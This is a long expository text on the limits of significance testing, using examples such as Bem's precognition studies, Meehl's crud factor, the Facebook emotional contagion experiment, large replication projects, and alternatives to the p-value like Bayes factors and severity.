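In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in one of psychology's leading journals, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show people sensing events before they happened. In the first, 100 students guessed which of two positions on a screen would show a picture, and the computer chose the position only afterwards. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (p = 0.01) but did no better than chance for other pictures. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, but many psychologists still did not believe that people can sense future events.

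Critics of Bem's nine precognition experiments could not reasonably put the results down to chance. If every null hypothesis were true and every test had a 5% error rate, eight or more rejections would occur about three times in ten billion. But the critics doubted that the error rate was 5%. If flexible analysis raised it to 60.7%, the rate in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, eight or more rejections would occur about 8% of the time. If precognition were real, with the average effect that Bem reported, each experiment would have roughly a 70% chance of being significant, and eight or more would be significant about 20% of the time. On these rough figures, the results favour precognition over flexible analysis by less than three to one, so anyone who thought precognition thousands of times less likely than flexible analysis had little reason to change their mind.

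Nobody has shown that Bem's analyses were that flexible. Bem and two co-authors replied that earlier studies had led them to predict an effect for erotic pictures alone, and that they had not explored the data. Gelman and Loken accept this account of Bem's motives but say that many other results would have fitted the theory too. If the students had scored significantly below chance on erotic pictures, the explanation could have been that arousal interfered with their precognition. If men had done better with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones, published work on sex differences would have explained it.

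Another reason for the refusal was what people already knew. Gelman and Loken calculate that someone who began with no opinion about the students' true success rate should be over 99% sure after the first experiment that it was above 50%. They reject that starting point because earlier researchers had tried to demonstrate precognition, and nobody had found conditions in which people could reliably guess right 53% of the time.

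Some results could have changed the critics' minds, so they weren't just refusing to let evidence count against a settled opinion. Gelman and Loken say that a preregistered experiment could have been convincing, though they guessed that it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding. Physicists treated OPERA the same way. They thought an undiscovered fault more likely than a faster-than-light neutrino, and they said what would settle it. In 2012 Jeff Galak and three colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, reported seven experiments that repeated Bem's work, with 3,289 participants in total. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

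## How a correct rejection can lead to a false conclusion

Suppose the null hypothesis is false and the test rejects it. Then the first three of the four claims in the first section are true: p is below the threshold, the test rejects, and a difference exists. The fourth, the research hypothesis, can still be false because it also includes a claim about the difference's size, direction, cause or meaning. A smaller p-value doesn't establish that this further claim is true, and it can accompany a less accurate estimate of the effect's size.

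### When almost every null hypothesis is false

No real coin has exactly a 50% chance of heads. If a coin's true chance is 50.1%, a test of 100 tosses is very unlikely to distinguish it from a fair one. With two million tosses, the test rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair about 80% of the time, and with ten million it almost always does.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl thought that most null hypotheses in psychology were false. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he argued that groups of people who differ in one respect, such as social class, differ at least slightly in nearly everything else. Their averages would match exactly only if every cause were equal in both groups or the differences cancelled out.

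Meehl (1990) illustrated this with a survey of 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors that he and David Lykken had analysed about twenty years earlier. They cross-tabulated all 990 pairs of 45 variables, including birth order, college plans and hobbies. If no pair had been related, about 5% would have been significant at the 0.05 threshold, but 92% were. Only children, for example, were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Meehl called these background correlations the **crud factor** and stressed that they were real, not false positives.

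He then asked how often a worthless theory would pass a test:

1. A researcher draws a theory at random from one pot and a pair of variables from another.
2. The researcher pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the two.
3. Some correlation almost always exists, so a large enough study detects it, and half the time it is positive.

With enough data, a theory with no truth in it therefore succeeds half the time. For a more typical study, Meehl assumed two groups of 37 people and an average correlation of 0.30 between variables. The test would then detect a difference 64% of the time, and the theory would predict its direction correctly in half of those cases, so it would succeed about one time in three.

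This changes the calculation for the thousand drugs, where a significant result raised a 10% prior probability to 64%. If a true theory still passes the test 80% of the time but a worthless one passes 32% of the time instead of 5%, the probability rises only to 22%. With unlimited data, a true theory always passes and a worthless one passes half the time, so the probability rises only to 18%. More data therefore make the test less informative. Meehl pointed out that in physics more data make the test harder to pass. A physical theory usually predicts a number, so a more precise measurement is more likely to reveal an error in the theory.

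A prediction that could easily have failed would help avoid this error, but predicting only a direction is not enough, since Meehl's worthless theories already do that. He compared getting the direction right to correctly forecasting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. In *Asking Statistical Questions*, Lakens ranks predictions by how many outcomes they rule out. A two-sided test rules out only an effect of exactly zero, a one-sided test rules out half the possibilities, and a theory that predicts a narrow range rules out most of them.

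Researchers whose theories cannot predict a range can instead widen the null hypothesis to cover every effect too small to matter. Coscrato, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable hypothesis tests*, call the widened null a pragmatic hypothesis. The test rejects it if the whole confidence interval lies outside the range of negligible effects, and accepts it if the whole interval lies inside. If the interval straddles the edge, the researcher stays undecided.

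Meehl's premise is also weaker for randomised experiments. In 1967 he thought that almost any treatment would have some effect, and predicted that ten hours without food would change how fast people name colours. By 1990 he was applying the crud factor only to studies of traits that people bring with them. Lakens lists several large experiments that failed to reject an exact null. In one, 4,493 people thought about either professors or hooligans before a general knowledge quiz, and the two groups' scores differed by 0.14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.71 to 1.00. The true difference may not be zero, but "enough data" to detect it may be more than psychologists can collect.

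The crud factor does not justify dismissing just any small effect, though *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), a review of the idea's history, found that researchers often use it that way. Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate information about the crud factor's average size in any field.

### A real effect too small to matter

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows friends' posts. For some users it left out between 10% and 90% of the posts that contained positive words, and for others it did the same with negative words. For control groups, it left out a similar number of posts at random. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as evidence that emotions spread through social networks. The paper became notorious because Facebook had not asked its users for permission. The journal's editor,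 Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, with a t-statistic of −5.63 and a p-value of about 0.00000002, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the drop was 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Users who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the average one would have written one fewer positive word every five weeks.

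Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For two equal groups with N people in total, d is roughly 2t/√N, which here gives 2 × 5.63 / √310,046, or 0.02. The same formula shows why p is a poor measure of a difference's size. With 100 people in each group instead of about 155,000, an observed d of 0.02 would have given p = 0.89.

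Coscrato and colleagues judge whether a difference matters by how accurately someone could guess a person's group from that person's result. If the word shares follow a bell curve, a d of 0.02 allows correct guesses 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If we call a difference negligible when it allows fewer than 55% correct guesses, d must be below about 0.25. The confidence interval for the Facebook effect, about 0.013 to 0.027, is well within that range. The experiment therefore strongly rejects the exact null hypothesis of no difference but accepts the pragmatic null hypothesis that the difference is negligible.

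Kramer and colleagues defended their result by arguing that even an effect of d = 0.001 would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook, and they suggested that the findings mattered for public health. (The 0.001 seems to be a slip, because it comes from a result with t = 2.71, which implies a d of about 0.01.) The multiplication is fair, but even a tiny effect adds up to a large total across a billion people, and that total does not show that anyone's health changed.

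Small effects sometimes matter. A cheap drug that prevents one death in a thousand, for example, is worth having. But the claim that an effect matters needs its own argument, as the title of *Not all effects are indispensable* implies. The Facebook result supports the claim that the feed slightly changes the words people write, but the public health claim needs evidence about health. For that kind of claim, researchers should say in advance what size of effect would matter and then report the estimate with its interval.

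### The wrong direction or an inflated size

In a small study, a significant estimate can be far larger than the truth. If a coin lands heads 52% of the time, it has to give at least 61 heads in 100 tosses for a two-sided test at the 5% level to reject fairness in favour of heads. Every such rejection therefore puts the bias at 11 points or more when it is really 2. About one rejection in eight would come from too many tails, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the coin favours tails.

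Gelman and Carlin named these errors in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). The **type S error** rate (S for sign) is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The **type M error** (M for magnitude), or exaggeration ratio, is the average magnitude of the significant estimates divided by the magnitude of the true effect.

They worked through the study of menstrual cycles and voting from the last section, which had reported a 17-point difference in voting preference with p = 0.035. Polls had moved by only 7 points in total during that whole campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the upper end of what was plausible. The calculation then goes as follows:

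1. A p-value of 0.035 means that the estimate was 2.1 standard errors from zero. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate, was therefore 17/2.1, or 8.1 points.
2. To be significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 15.9 points in either direction.
3. If the true difference is 2 points, the estimate exceeds +15.9 in 4.3% of studies and falls below −15.9 in 1.4%. The power is the sum, about 6%.
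4. Of the significant results, 1.4/5.7, or 24%, have the wrong sign.
5. Even the smallest significant estimate is eight times the true effect, and the average one is 9.7 times too large.

Gelman and Carlin's other example was a 2007 claim that attractive parents have more daughters. Among the most attractive parents in a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex of babies mostly shift the share of girls by less than one or two percentage points, so they tried three smaller values for the true difference.

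| Study | Assumed true difference | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 2 points | 6% | 24% | 9.7 times |
| Attractive parents | 1 point | 6% | 19% | 8 times |
| Attractive parents | 0.3 points | 5% | 40% | 25 times |
| Attractive parents | 0.1 points | 5% | 46% | 77 times |
| Any study with 80% power | 2.8 standard errors | 80% | almost never | 1.12 times |

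Sign errors are a real worry only when power is below about 10%, but exaggeration is a problem at higher power too. At 50% power, the average significant estimate is about 1.4 times the true effect, which is one reason estimates tend to shrink when other researchers repeat a study.

Gelman and Carlin argue that a significant result from a small study is guaranteed to be an overestimate, though many researchers find such a result especially impressive because it succeeded against the odds. A stricter threshold would not help. At 0.01, the voting study would have needed an estimate of at least 20.9 points to be significant, more than ten times the plausible effect. Greater precision does help, and it comes from better measurements or more people. Measuring a one-point difference in the share of girls with a standard error of half a point would take about 20,000 parents in each group.

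Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that the new terms are useful. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the type S error conceptually incoherent because it only removes the possibility of an effect of exactly zero, and says that its probability is the same as either the type I error rate of a directional test or a false discovery rate. In the voting study, the first of these is 1.4%, the share of all studies in which the test rejects in the wrong direction, which is below the 2.5% that each tail allows. The second is 24%, the share of rejections that are in the wrong direction. The two figures are related in the same way as the false positive rate and the false positive risk.

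In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and his co-authors recommend testing against a minimum effect, correcting published estimates for selection, and reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant. For the voting study that is 15.9 points. Calculating it doesn't require a guess at the true effect, but a reader still has to know something about elections to see that 15.9 points is absurd. In a reply that Lakens posted, Gelman agreed that Type S and Type M calculations rest on strong assumptions. He said he seldom uses them because he seldom selects results by significance, but he still recommends them to people who do.

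### A different cause

Meehl (1967) thought a father's religion would almost certainly be related to how fast his child names colours, partly because both are related to social class.

Suppose 70% of the children in one denomination are middle-class, compared with 40% in another. Suppose also that middle-class children name 50 colours a minute on average and other children 46, whatever their religion. The denominations then average 48.8 and 47.6. With 1,000 children from each and a standard deviation of 10, this difference gives p = 0.007.

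The rejection is correct because the two denominations do differ, but it is wrong to conclude that a religious upbringing speeds up colour naming. Social class is a **confounder**, a factor that is related to the supposed cause and also affects the outcome. Which of the four claims fail depends on how the null is worded. If the null is that the two averages are equal, it is false, and only the research hypothesis fails. If the null is that religion has no effect on colour naming, it is true, and claim 3 fails as well. The p-value is 0.007 either way, since the test uses only the children's scores.

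Comparing children within each class would make this gap vanish, but only because the example has a single confounder that the researcher knows about and can measure. Koerding argues in *The Crud Factor* that in real observational data the shared variation is spread over so many dimensions that general statistical adjustment cannot remove it, and that a larger sample only lets researchers measure it more precisely. Randomly assigning people to groups does remove confounding between people on average, even from factors nobody has thought of.

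Random assignment can show that a treatment had an effect without showing which part of the treatment caused it. In the Facebook experiment, users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote slightly more negative words. Kramer and colleagues argued that simple mimicry could not explain this. Panger pointed out that removing positive posts also raises the share of negative ones. About 47% of posts contained positive words and 22% contained negative ones. Removing half of the positive posts would raise the negative share to 29%, so users could have been copying a more negative feed. This assumes that few posts contained both kinds of word, and Kramer told Panger he did not know how many did. An experiment that changed the number of positive posts but kept the negative share constant could test whether seeing fewer positive posts has an effect of its own.

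### The wrong measure, or other people

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' posts influence "our own moods", but they had counted words in posts. Their software marked a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list, and they cited earlier research in which such counts matched people's reports of their well-being. According to Panger, Kramer's earlier check of the method used an average of 244 status updates per person, while the experiment had about five.

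Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into …*, tested whether the emotion words people use online reflect how they feel. In four studies, young adults reported their feelings throughout the day, and their use of emotion words on Facebook neither predicted those reports nor followed from them. In simulations with many more observations, the relationship became significant, but in three of six models it ran in the wrong direction. When human judges rated how emotional the posts were, their ratings did predict how people felt. So the users in the experiment changed their wording, but the evidence that they felt any different is weak. Asking some of them how they felt would have tested that claim better than adding another million users.

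Consistent answers to a questionnaire don't show that it measures what its name suggests. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes an earlier study in which 400 people answered a standard scale about whether intelligence can change, with the word "intelligence" replaced by the nonsense word "gavagai". The scale still had high internal consistency. Two groups could differ significantly in their "gavagai" scores, and the difference would be real, but nobody could say what the scores measured.

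A conclusion can also be true of the people in a study but false of others. The Facebook users all read the site in English, during one week, with the News Feed as it worked in 2012. Rejecting the null for them does not establish a claim about social networks in general. Gelman and Carlin note that an effect in the human sciences can be positive in one population and negative in another, in which case concluding that "there is an effect" misleads people in both. More data from the same source would shrink the p-value without solving this problem. Repeating the study with other people, in another place or year, would test whether the conclusion holds more widely.

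Researchers can abuse the same point to protect a finding. When a replication fails, they can always say that some unnoticed condition was different. Lakens recalls how Galileo mocked the claim that the Babylonians cooked eggs by whirling them in slings. Galileo had eggs, slings and strong men to whirl them, but his eggs only cooled. Since the only difference was that his men were not Babylonian, he mockingly concluded that being Babylonian must be what hardens an egg. An explanation based on a different condition deserves attention if its author names the condition in advance and then runs the study with and without it.

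## How often published significant results hold up

A reader can seldom tell from a paper whether its authors rejected a true null hypothesis, but other researchers can test the claim again with new data, which is called a **replication**. When teams have repeated many published studies, about half of the significant results have been significant again. That rate is lower than most researchers expect, but it does not mean that the other half were false.

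### The SCORE replications

Most earlier projects covered one discipline. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covered six: business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The project was part of SCORE, a research programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of published claims.

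The team randomly drew 3,900 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and then randomly chose 1,500 of these as candidates for replication. Each contained a positive result, usually one with p below 0.05. After that, selection depended on which studies researchers had the money, skills and interest to repeat. They started on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample and 35% of the completed replications.

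For 98 papers the replicators collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used. They obtained the original materials where they could, sent their plans to reviewers (including an original author, if one agreed) and registered the plans in advance. Median power to detect an effect as large as the original was 99.6%.

| Result of the replication | Share of 274 claims | Share of 164 papers |
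|---|---|---|
| Significant, same direction as the original | 55.1% | 49.3% |
| Significant, opposite direction | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Not significant | 35.8% | 40.4% |

In the last column, each claim from a paper with three claims counts as a third. The 95% confidence interval for the 49.3% runs from 43.8% to 54.7%. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and differences of this size would be common even if every discipline had the same underlying rate.

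The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that is associated with the other, so the typical effect dropped from about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

### Earlier projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) replicated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a positive result, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when replicated. About 89 would be expected to do so if all the original effects were real and accurately estimated. The average effect fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

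Other projects had higher success rates. Economists repeated 18 laboratory experiments, and 11 replicated (61%). Of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, 13 replicated (62%). Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychology findings at many sites with very large samples, and 14 replicated (50%).

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts that researchers had made for 103 findings in these four projects. The forecasters had links to the original papers and details of the planned replications. They traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the final price can serve as an estimate of the probability. On average the prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did, so the forecasters put too much trust in significant results.

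### Smaller p-values, more successes

The Open Science Collaboration's counts show how often findings replicated at different original p-values. The second row below comes from subtracting one of its published counts from another.

| Original p-value | Replicated |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Above 0.04 | 2 of 11 (18%) |

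(These successes add up to 34, one fewer than the project's total.) Nearly all the advantage was in results with p below 0.001. Findings with p = 0.01 held up no more often than those with p = 0.03, though the groups are too small to rule out a modest difference.

In the pooled data, about 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Gordon and colleagues' 103 findings include 40 from the psychology project, so the two results are not independent. The 74% is also an average over all p-values of 0.005 or less, and the table above suggests that a result just under 0.005 is less likely to replicate than that. The next section discusses a proposal by some statisticians to lower the threshold to 0.005.

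Forecasts of replication based on the original p-value are hard to improve on. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a prediction market whose opening prices came from the original p-values. The opening prices correctly classified 76% of the replication outcomes, compared with 69% for the prices after trading.

None of this shows that the results with larger p-values were false. Small p-values come from large effects and precise studies, and large effects are also easier to find a second time. The pattern would appear even if every effect were real, as long as some were bigger than others.

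### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues scored the same replications in 13 ways, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate counts a replication as successful if pooling it with the original study gives a significant result. Because the original was already significant, the pooled result is more likely to be significant too, and this criterion makes sense only if the published results are an unbiased selection. The lowest rate counts a replication as successful if its confidence interval contains the original estimate. This treats the original estimate as exact, and a replication can fail because it found a larger effect.

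A third criterion, called "small telescopes", gave a replication rate of 69%. It counts a replication as a failure only if its effect is significantly smaller than the effect the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting, so an inconclusive replication passes.

The 49.3% figure uses the most common criterion for a successful replication, which is p below 0.05 with an effect in the same direction as the original. Like any threshold, it can put nearly identical results on opposite sides, and it counts a significant effect a tenth of the original size as a success. Karolinska Institutet (2026) wrote on its news page that 49% of the results "could be replicated with a similar result", which is too generous because the median effect fell by more than half.

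*There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (Lakens, 2026) defends the common criterion. If the original researchers made their claim by rejecting a null hypothesis at a fixed threshold, replicators should check whether the same rule leads to the same claim. If the original claim also specified an effect size, they should compare sizes too. Lakens thinks the other 11 measures are legitimate statistics for different questions. This is a good reason to prefer two criteria to thirteen, but a rule for deciding whether researchers may repeat a claim doesn't measure how many of the original claims were true.

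### What a failed replication leaves open

As with the coin, failing to reject is weak evidence for the null hypothesis when power is low. The SCORE replications had high power only if the true effects were as large as originally reported, and significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. A sample of 206, the median in the original studies, gives about 95% power to detect a correlation of 0.25 but about 30% to detect one of 0.10. Even the replications' median sample of 545 gives only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10.

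A replication may also test something different from the original study. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice assumes something about what mattered in the original, and the assumption may be wrong. Later data can also give a different answer because people have changed, even if the original finding was right for its time.

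If the failed replications had mostly missed real effects, their p-values should cluster towards 0.05, whereas true null hypotheses would spread them evenly. In the psychology project, the 64 non-significant p-values were spread widely, with slightly more small ones than an even spread would give. A test of whether all 64 null hypotheses could be true gave p = 0.048, which is weak evidence that at least one replication missed a real effect. In most of the others, the effect seems to have been absent or too small for the replication to detect.

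A successful replication is also inconclusive. A repeat of the denomination study that again did not account for social class would find the same gap in colour naming, but it would add no support for the religious explanation.

### How many findings were false?

The false positive risk formula shows why a rate near one half does not settle how many of the original rejections were mistaken. Write F for the false positive risk among the original findings. A mistaken finding has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction, and a correct one succeeds as often as the replication's power allows. So:

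replication rate = (1 − F) × replication power + F × 0.025

The rows below assume that every real effect is equally detectable and that the replications have 2.6 times as many participants as the originals, as the median sample sizes in SCORE imply. Each row gives a replication rate of 49.3%.

| Power of the original studies | Power of the replications | Share of tested hypotheses that are true | False positive risk |
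|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | over 99% | 6% | 52% |
| 50% | 89% | 11% | 46% |
| 30% | 65% | 34% | 25% |
| 25% | 55% | 61% | 11% |
| 22% | 49% | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, researchers ran good studies of mostly false ideas, and about half of their findings were wrong. In the last row, all the ideas were true, but the studies were too small to show it reliably. Ioannidis's claim that most published findings are false would be correct in the first row but far from correct in the last.

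The smaller effects in replications do not distinguish the two cases either. In the first row, replications of the false findings average zero, which pulls the overall average down to about half of the original estimates. In the last row, the average also falls to about half, because the underpowered studies could reach significance only if they overestimated the effect.

The table also assumes that the original tests kept their 5% error rate. If p-hacking had raised it to 30%, the share of true hypotheses in the first row would have to be 26% instead of 6%. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses and found no effect or nothing conclusive in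 24%. These figures measure how much results depend on the analyst, but they don't show that the original authors chose their analysis because it gave a significant result.

Larger replications can help tell the rows apart, which the success rate alone cannot do. If the last row were right, the success rate should climb towards 100% as the samples grow, while in the first row it would stay near one half. When a first attempt failed, the project on *Nature* and *Science* papers collected more data until it had 90% power to detect an effect half as large as the original. Eight of its 21 findings still failed to replicate. Many Labs 2 used even larger samples and failed to replicate half of its findings, though it set a stricter threshold of 0.0001. Neither project chose its studies at random from a whole field, but together they make it hard to blame all the failures on low-powered replications.

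All these figures also cover only positive results. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues counted every reported claim and estimated that 89.6% were significant. Selecting only significant results favours exaggerated estimates, so replications should find somewhat smaller effects even if nobody did anything wrong. The replication rate does not measure how often researchers missed real effects and published nothing.

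### Right direction, wrong verdict

The formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) object, as Meehl did, that few effects are exactly zero, and add that power varies continuously from study to study. They collected results from about 180,000 studies in 16 databases and divided each estimate by its standard error. After adjusting for the tendency to publish significant results, they estimated how large the true effects were relative to the noise. This let them calculate what would happen if somebody repeated a study exactly, with the same sample size.

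For an original result with p = 0.05, the chance that a repeat study would be significant in the same direction was between 30% and 44%, depending on the database. The chance that the original estimate had the right sign was between 85% and 97%. A field can therefore have a poor replication rate even if nearly all of its significant findings have the right sign. Van Zwet and colleagues limit their optimism to studies that give no particular reason for distrust, because their calculation does not account for fraud or flexible analysis.

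This is a strong argument against treating every failed replication as a refutation, but the SCORE results fit the model badly. The model predicts that 73% of the significant claims in the SCORE sample would succeed in an exact repeat. Only 49% succeeded, even though most of the replications were larger than the original studies. The model also gives these claims a 99% chance of having the right sign, yet 9.7% of the papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction when replicated. Even if every null hypothesis were true, chance would produce such a result only about 2.5% of the time.

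Flexible analysis in the original studies could explain many of the failures to replicate, but it would not by itself produce so many significant results in the opposite direction. Those more likely arose because the effect differed between the two studies, as the people, the measurements or the year had changed. The two rejections could then both be correct, but neither would show that the effect has the same direction everywhere.

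## Other ways to state what the data support

The p-value for the 61 heads measures only how often a fair coin would give a count at least that lopsided. Statisticians have proposed several other measures to report beside it or in its place. The 61 heads look like fairly good evidence of a biased coin by some of these measures and almost no evidence by others, because each compares the data with something different.

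### Counting surprise in coin tosses

The simplest alternative only changes the p-value's scale. The **S-value**, or surprisal, is s = −log₂(p), the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would have probability p. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2019) recommends it because people have a better feel for how surprising ten heads in a row would be than for small probabilities.

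For 61 heads, p is 0.035 and the S-value is 4.8 bits, where one bit is the surprise of getting heads on one toss of a fair coin. The result is therefore slightly less surprising than five heads in a row. For 60 heads, the S-value is 4.1 bits. The 0.05 threshold corresponds to 4.3 bits, so only the 61-head result is significant, although the two S-values differ by less than one bit. Before they announce a discovery, particle physicists require a result five standard deviations from the null, or about 22 bits.

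Rafi and Greenland also want researchers to compute p-values and S-values for hypotheses other than the null. Their example is a study of 2,837 pregnancies in which the mother had filled prescriptions for certain antidepressants. After the fullest adjustment for other differences, the children's rate of autism diagnoses was 1.61 times that of unexposed children, with a 95% interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just includes 1, the paper reported no association, and the press repeated it. Rafi and Greenland calculate 4.3 bits of information against the hypothesis of no association and only 1.4 bits against the hypothesis that the rate doubles, so the data fit a doubling better than they fit no association.

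An S-value is also hard to mistake for the probability of a hypothesis, since it is above 1 whenever p is below 0.5. But it has all the other limits of the p-value. It depends on the same assumptions, and it measures only information against a hypothesis, not support for one. Rafi and Greenland admit that there is little evidence that this or any alternative reform improves what researchers write.

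### Comparing one hypothesis with another

A p-value involves only one hypothesis, which can lead to odd results. *What a significance test computes* gave p-values for 60 heads of 0.028 (one-sided) and 0.057 (two-sided). At the 5% threshold, the first lets the tester conclude that the coin favours heads, but the second does not let the tester conclude that it is biased. *The One-Sided P-Value Paradox*, a post on Etz's blog, points out that this breaks a rule of logic, because anyone entitled to conclude that the coin favours heads is also entitled to conclude that it is biased.

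A **likelihood ratio** compares two hypotheses directly by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. It uses only the result that occurred, so unlike a p-value, it doesn't require choosing which more extreme results to count.

| Chance of heads | Probability of exactly 61 heads in 100 | Ratio to a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71% | 1 |
| 55% | 3.9% | 5.5 |
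| 60% | 8.0% | 11.2 |
| 61% | 8.2% | 11.5 |
| 70% | 1.3% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 0.07% | 0.1 |

The best-fitting bias is 61%, the observed proportion of heads. It makes the data 11.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. The test rejected the fair coin, but the data are still ten times as probable with a fair coin as with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Whether 61 heads are evidence that the coin is biased therefore depends on which bias is compared with a fair coin.

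Multiplying the prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If someone thought a fair coin ten times as probable as a 60% coin before the tosses, the ratio of 11.2 makes the two about equally probable. The ratio doesn't depend on the prior odds, so people who disagree about the coin can agree on the ratio.

### Spreading the bets

The figure of 11.5 overstates the evidence for a biased coin, because the tester chose the 61% after seeing the tosses. Someone who says only that the coin is biased has not predicted 61 heads. A **Bayes factor** accounts for that vagueness. It is a likelihood ratio in which a hypothesis can spread probability over many effect sizes, and the hypothesis's likelihood is the average over all of them, weighted by those probabilities.

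Suppose that, before the tosses, a biased coin is equally likely to have any chance of heads from 0% to 100%. Then every count of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the probability of 61 heads is 1/101, or 0.99%. For a fair coin, the probability is 0.71%. The Bayes factor is 0.99/0.71, or about 1.4 in favour of a biased coin. Someone who began with even odds would end up 58% sure that the coin was biased.

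That seems weak for a significant result, partly because of the prior. Half of the bets were on coins that land heads less than 25% or more than 75% of the time, and few people would expect to come across such a coin. If the bets cover only 30% to 70%, the Bayes factor is about 3.4. If they cover only 50% to 70%, because the tester had reason to suspect a bias towards heads, it is about 6.7. None of these is the one true Bayes factor, because each depends on its prior. A reader who sees only "BF = 6.7" should therefore ask what prior was used, just as a reader of a p-value needs to know the null hypothesis.

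### How severely the test probed a claim

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, hold that data support a claim only if the test would very probably have produced a result less favorable to the claim had it been false. They compare this to an exam, where a high mark is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if a student who hadn't would almost never score so well. Mayo rejects the idea that evidence has to make a hypothesis more probable.

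**Severity** puts a number on this for each claim, given the data. For the claim that the coin's chance of heads is above 55%:

1. Suppose the claim is only just false, so that the chance is exactly 55%.
2. Work out how often 100 tosses would then give fewer than 61 heads.
3. The answer, 87%, is the severity with which the claim has passed.

The severity is 0.98 for "above 50%" and 0.54 for "above 60%". So 61 heads are good grounds for saying that the coin favours heads, fair grounds for saying that it lands heads more than 55% of the time, and poor grounds for saying more than 60%. A coin that lands heads exactly 60% of the time gives 61 or more heads in 46% of attempts, so a result this high would often occur even if "above 60%" were false.

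That 46% is also the test's power against the 60% coin. When a result only just reaches significance, the more power the test had to detect a bias of a given size, the less severely it has tested the claim that the bias is bigger than that. Many people assume the reverse and are more impressed by a barely significant result when it comes from a very powerful study.

Mayo and Spanos treat severity as a property of the test procedure and the claim together, so a severity of 0.98 does not mean that the coin has a 98% chance of favouring heads. Rafi and Greenland regard a graph of severities as a special case of a graph they recommend, which plots a p-value for every possible effect size. The arithmetic supports this view, since 0.98 is one minus the one-sided p-value. Severity adds a rule about which claims to make, and that rule would have prevented the inflated estimates that Gelman and Carlin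 described from being accepted as findings about effect size.

### A million tosses

The measures conflict most in large samples. Suppose a coin gives 501,054 heads in a million tosses. That is 2.1 standard deviations above the average for a fair coin, so p is again 0.035.

| Measure | 61 heads in 100 | 501,054 heads in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for a fair coin | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| S-value | 4.8 bits | 4.8 bits |
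| Best-fitting bias against a fair coin | 11.5 to 1 | 9.2 to 1 |
| Bayes factor, every bias equally likely | 1.4 to 1 for a biased coin | 86 to 1 for a fair coin |
| Severity of "above 50%" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Severity of "above 55%" | 0.87 | 0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 50.7% to 70.6% | 50.01% to 50.20% |

Someone who started with even odds that the coin was fair would now be 99% sure that it was, even though the test rejects fairness on the same data. Statisticians call this the **Jeffreys–Lindley paradox**, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley.

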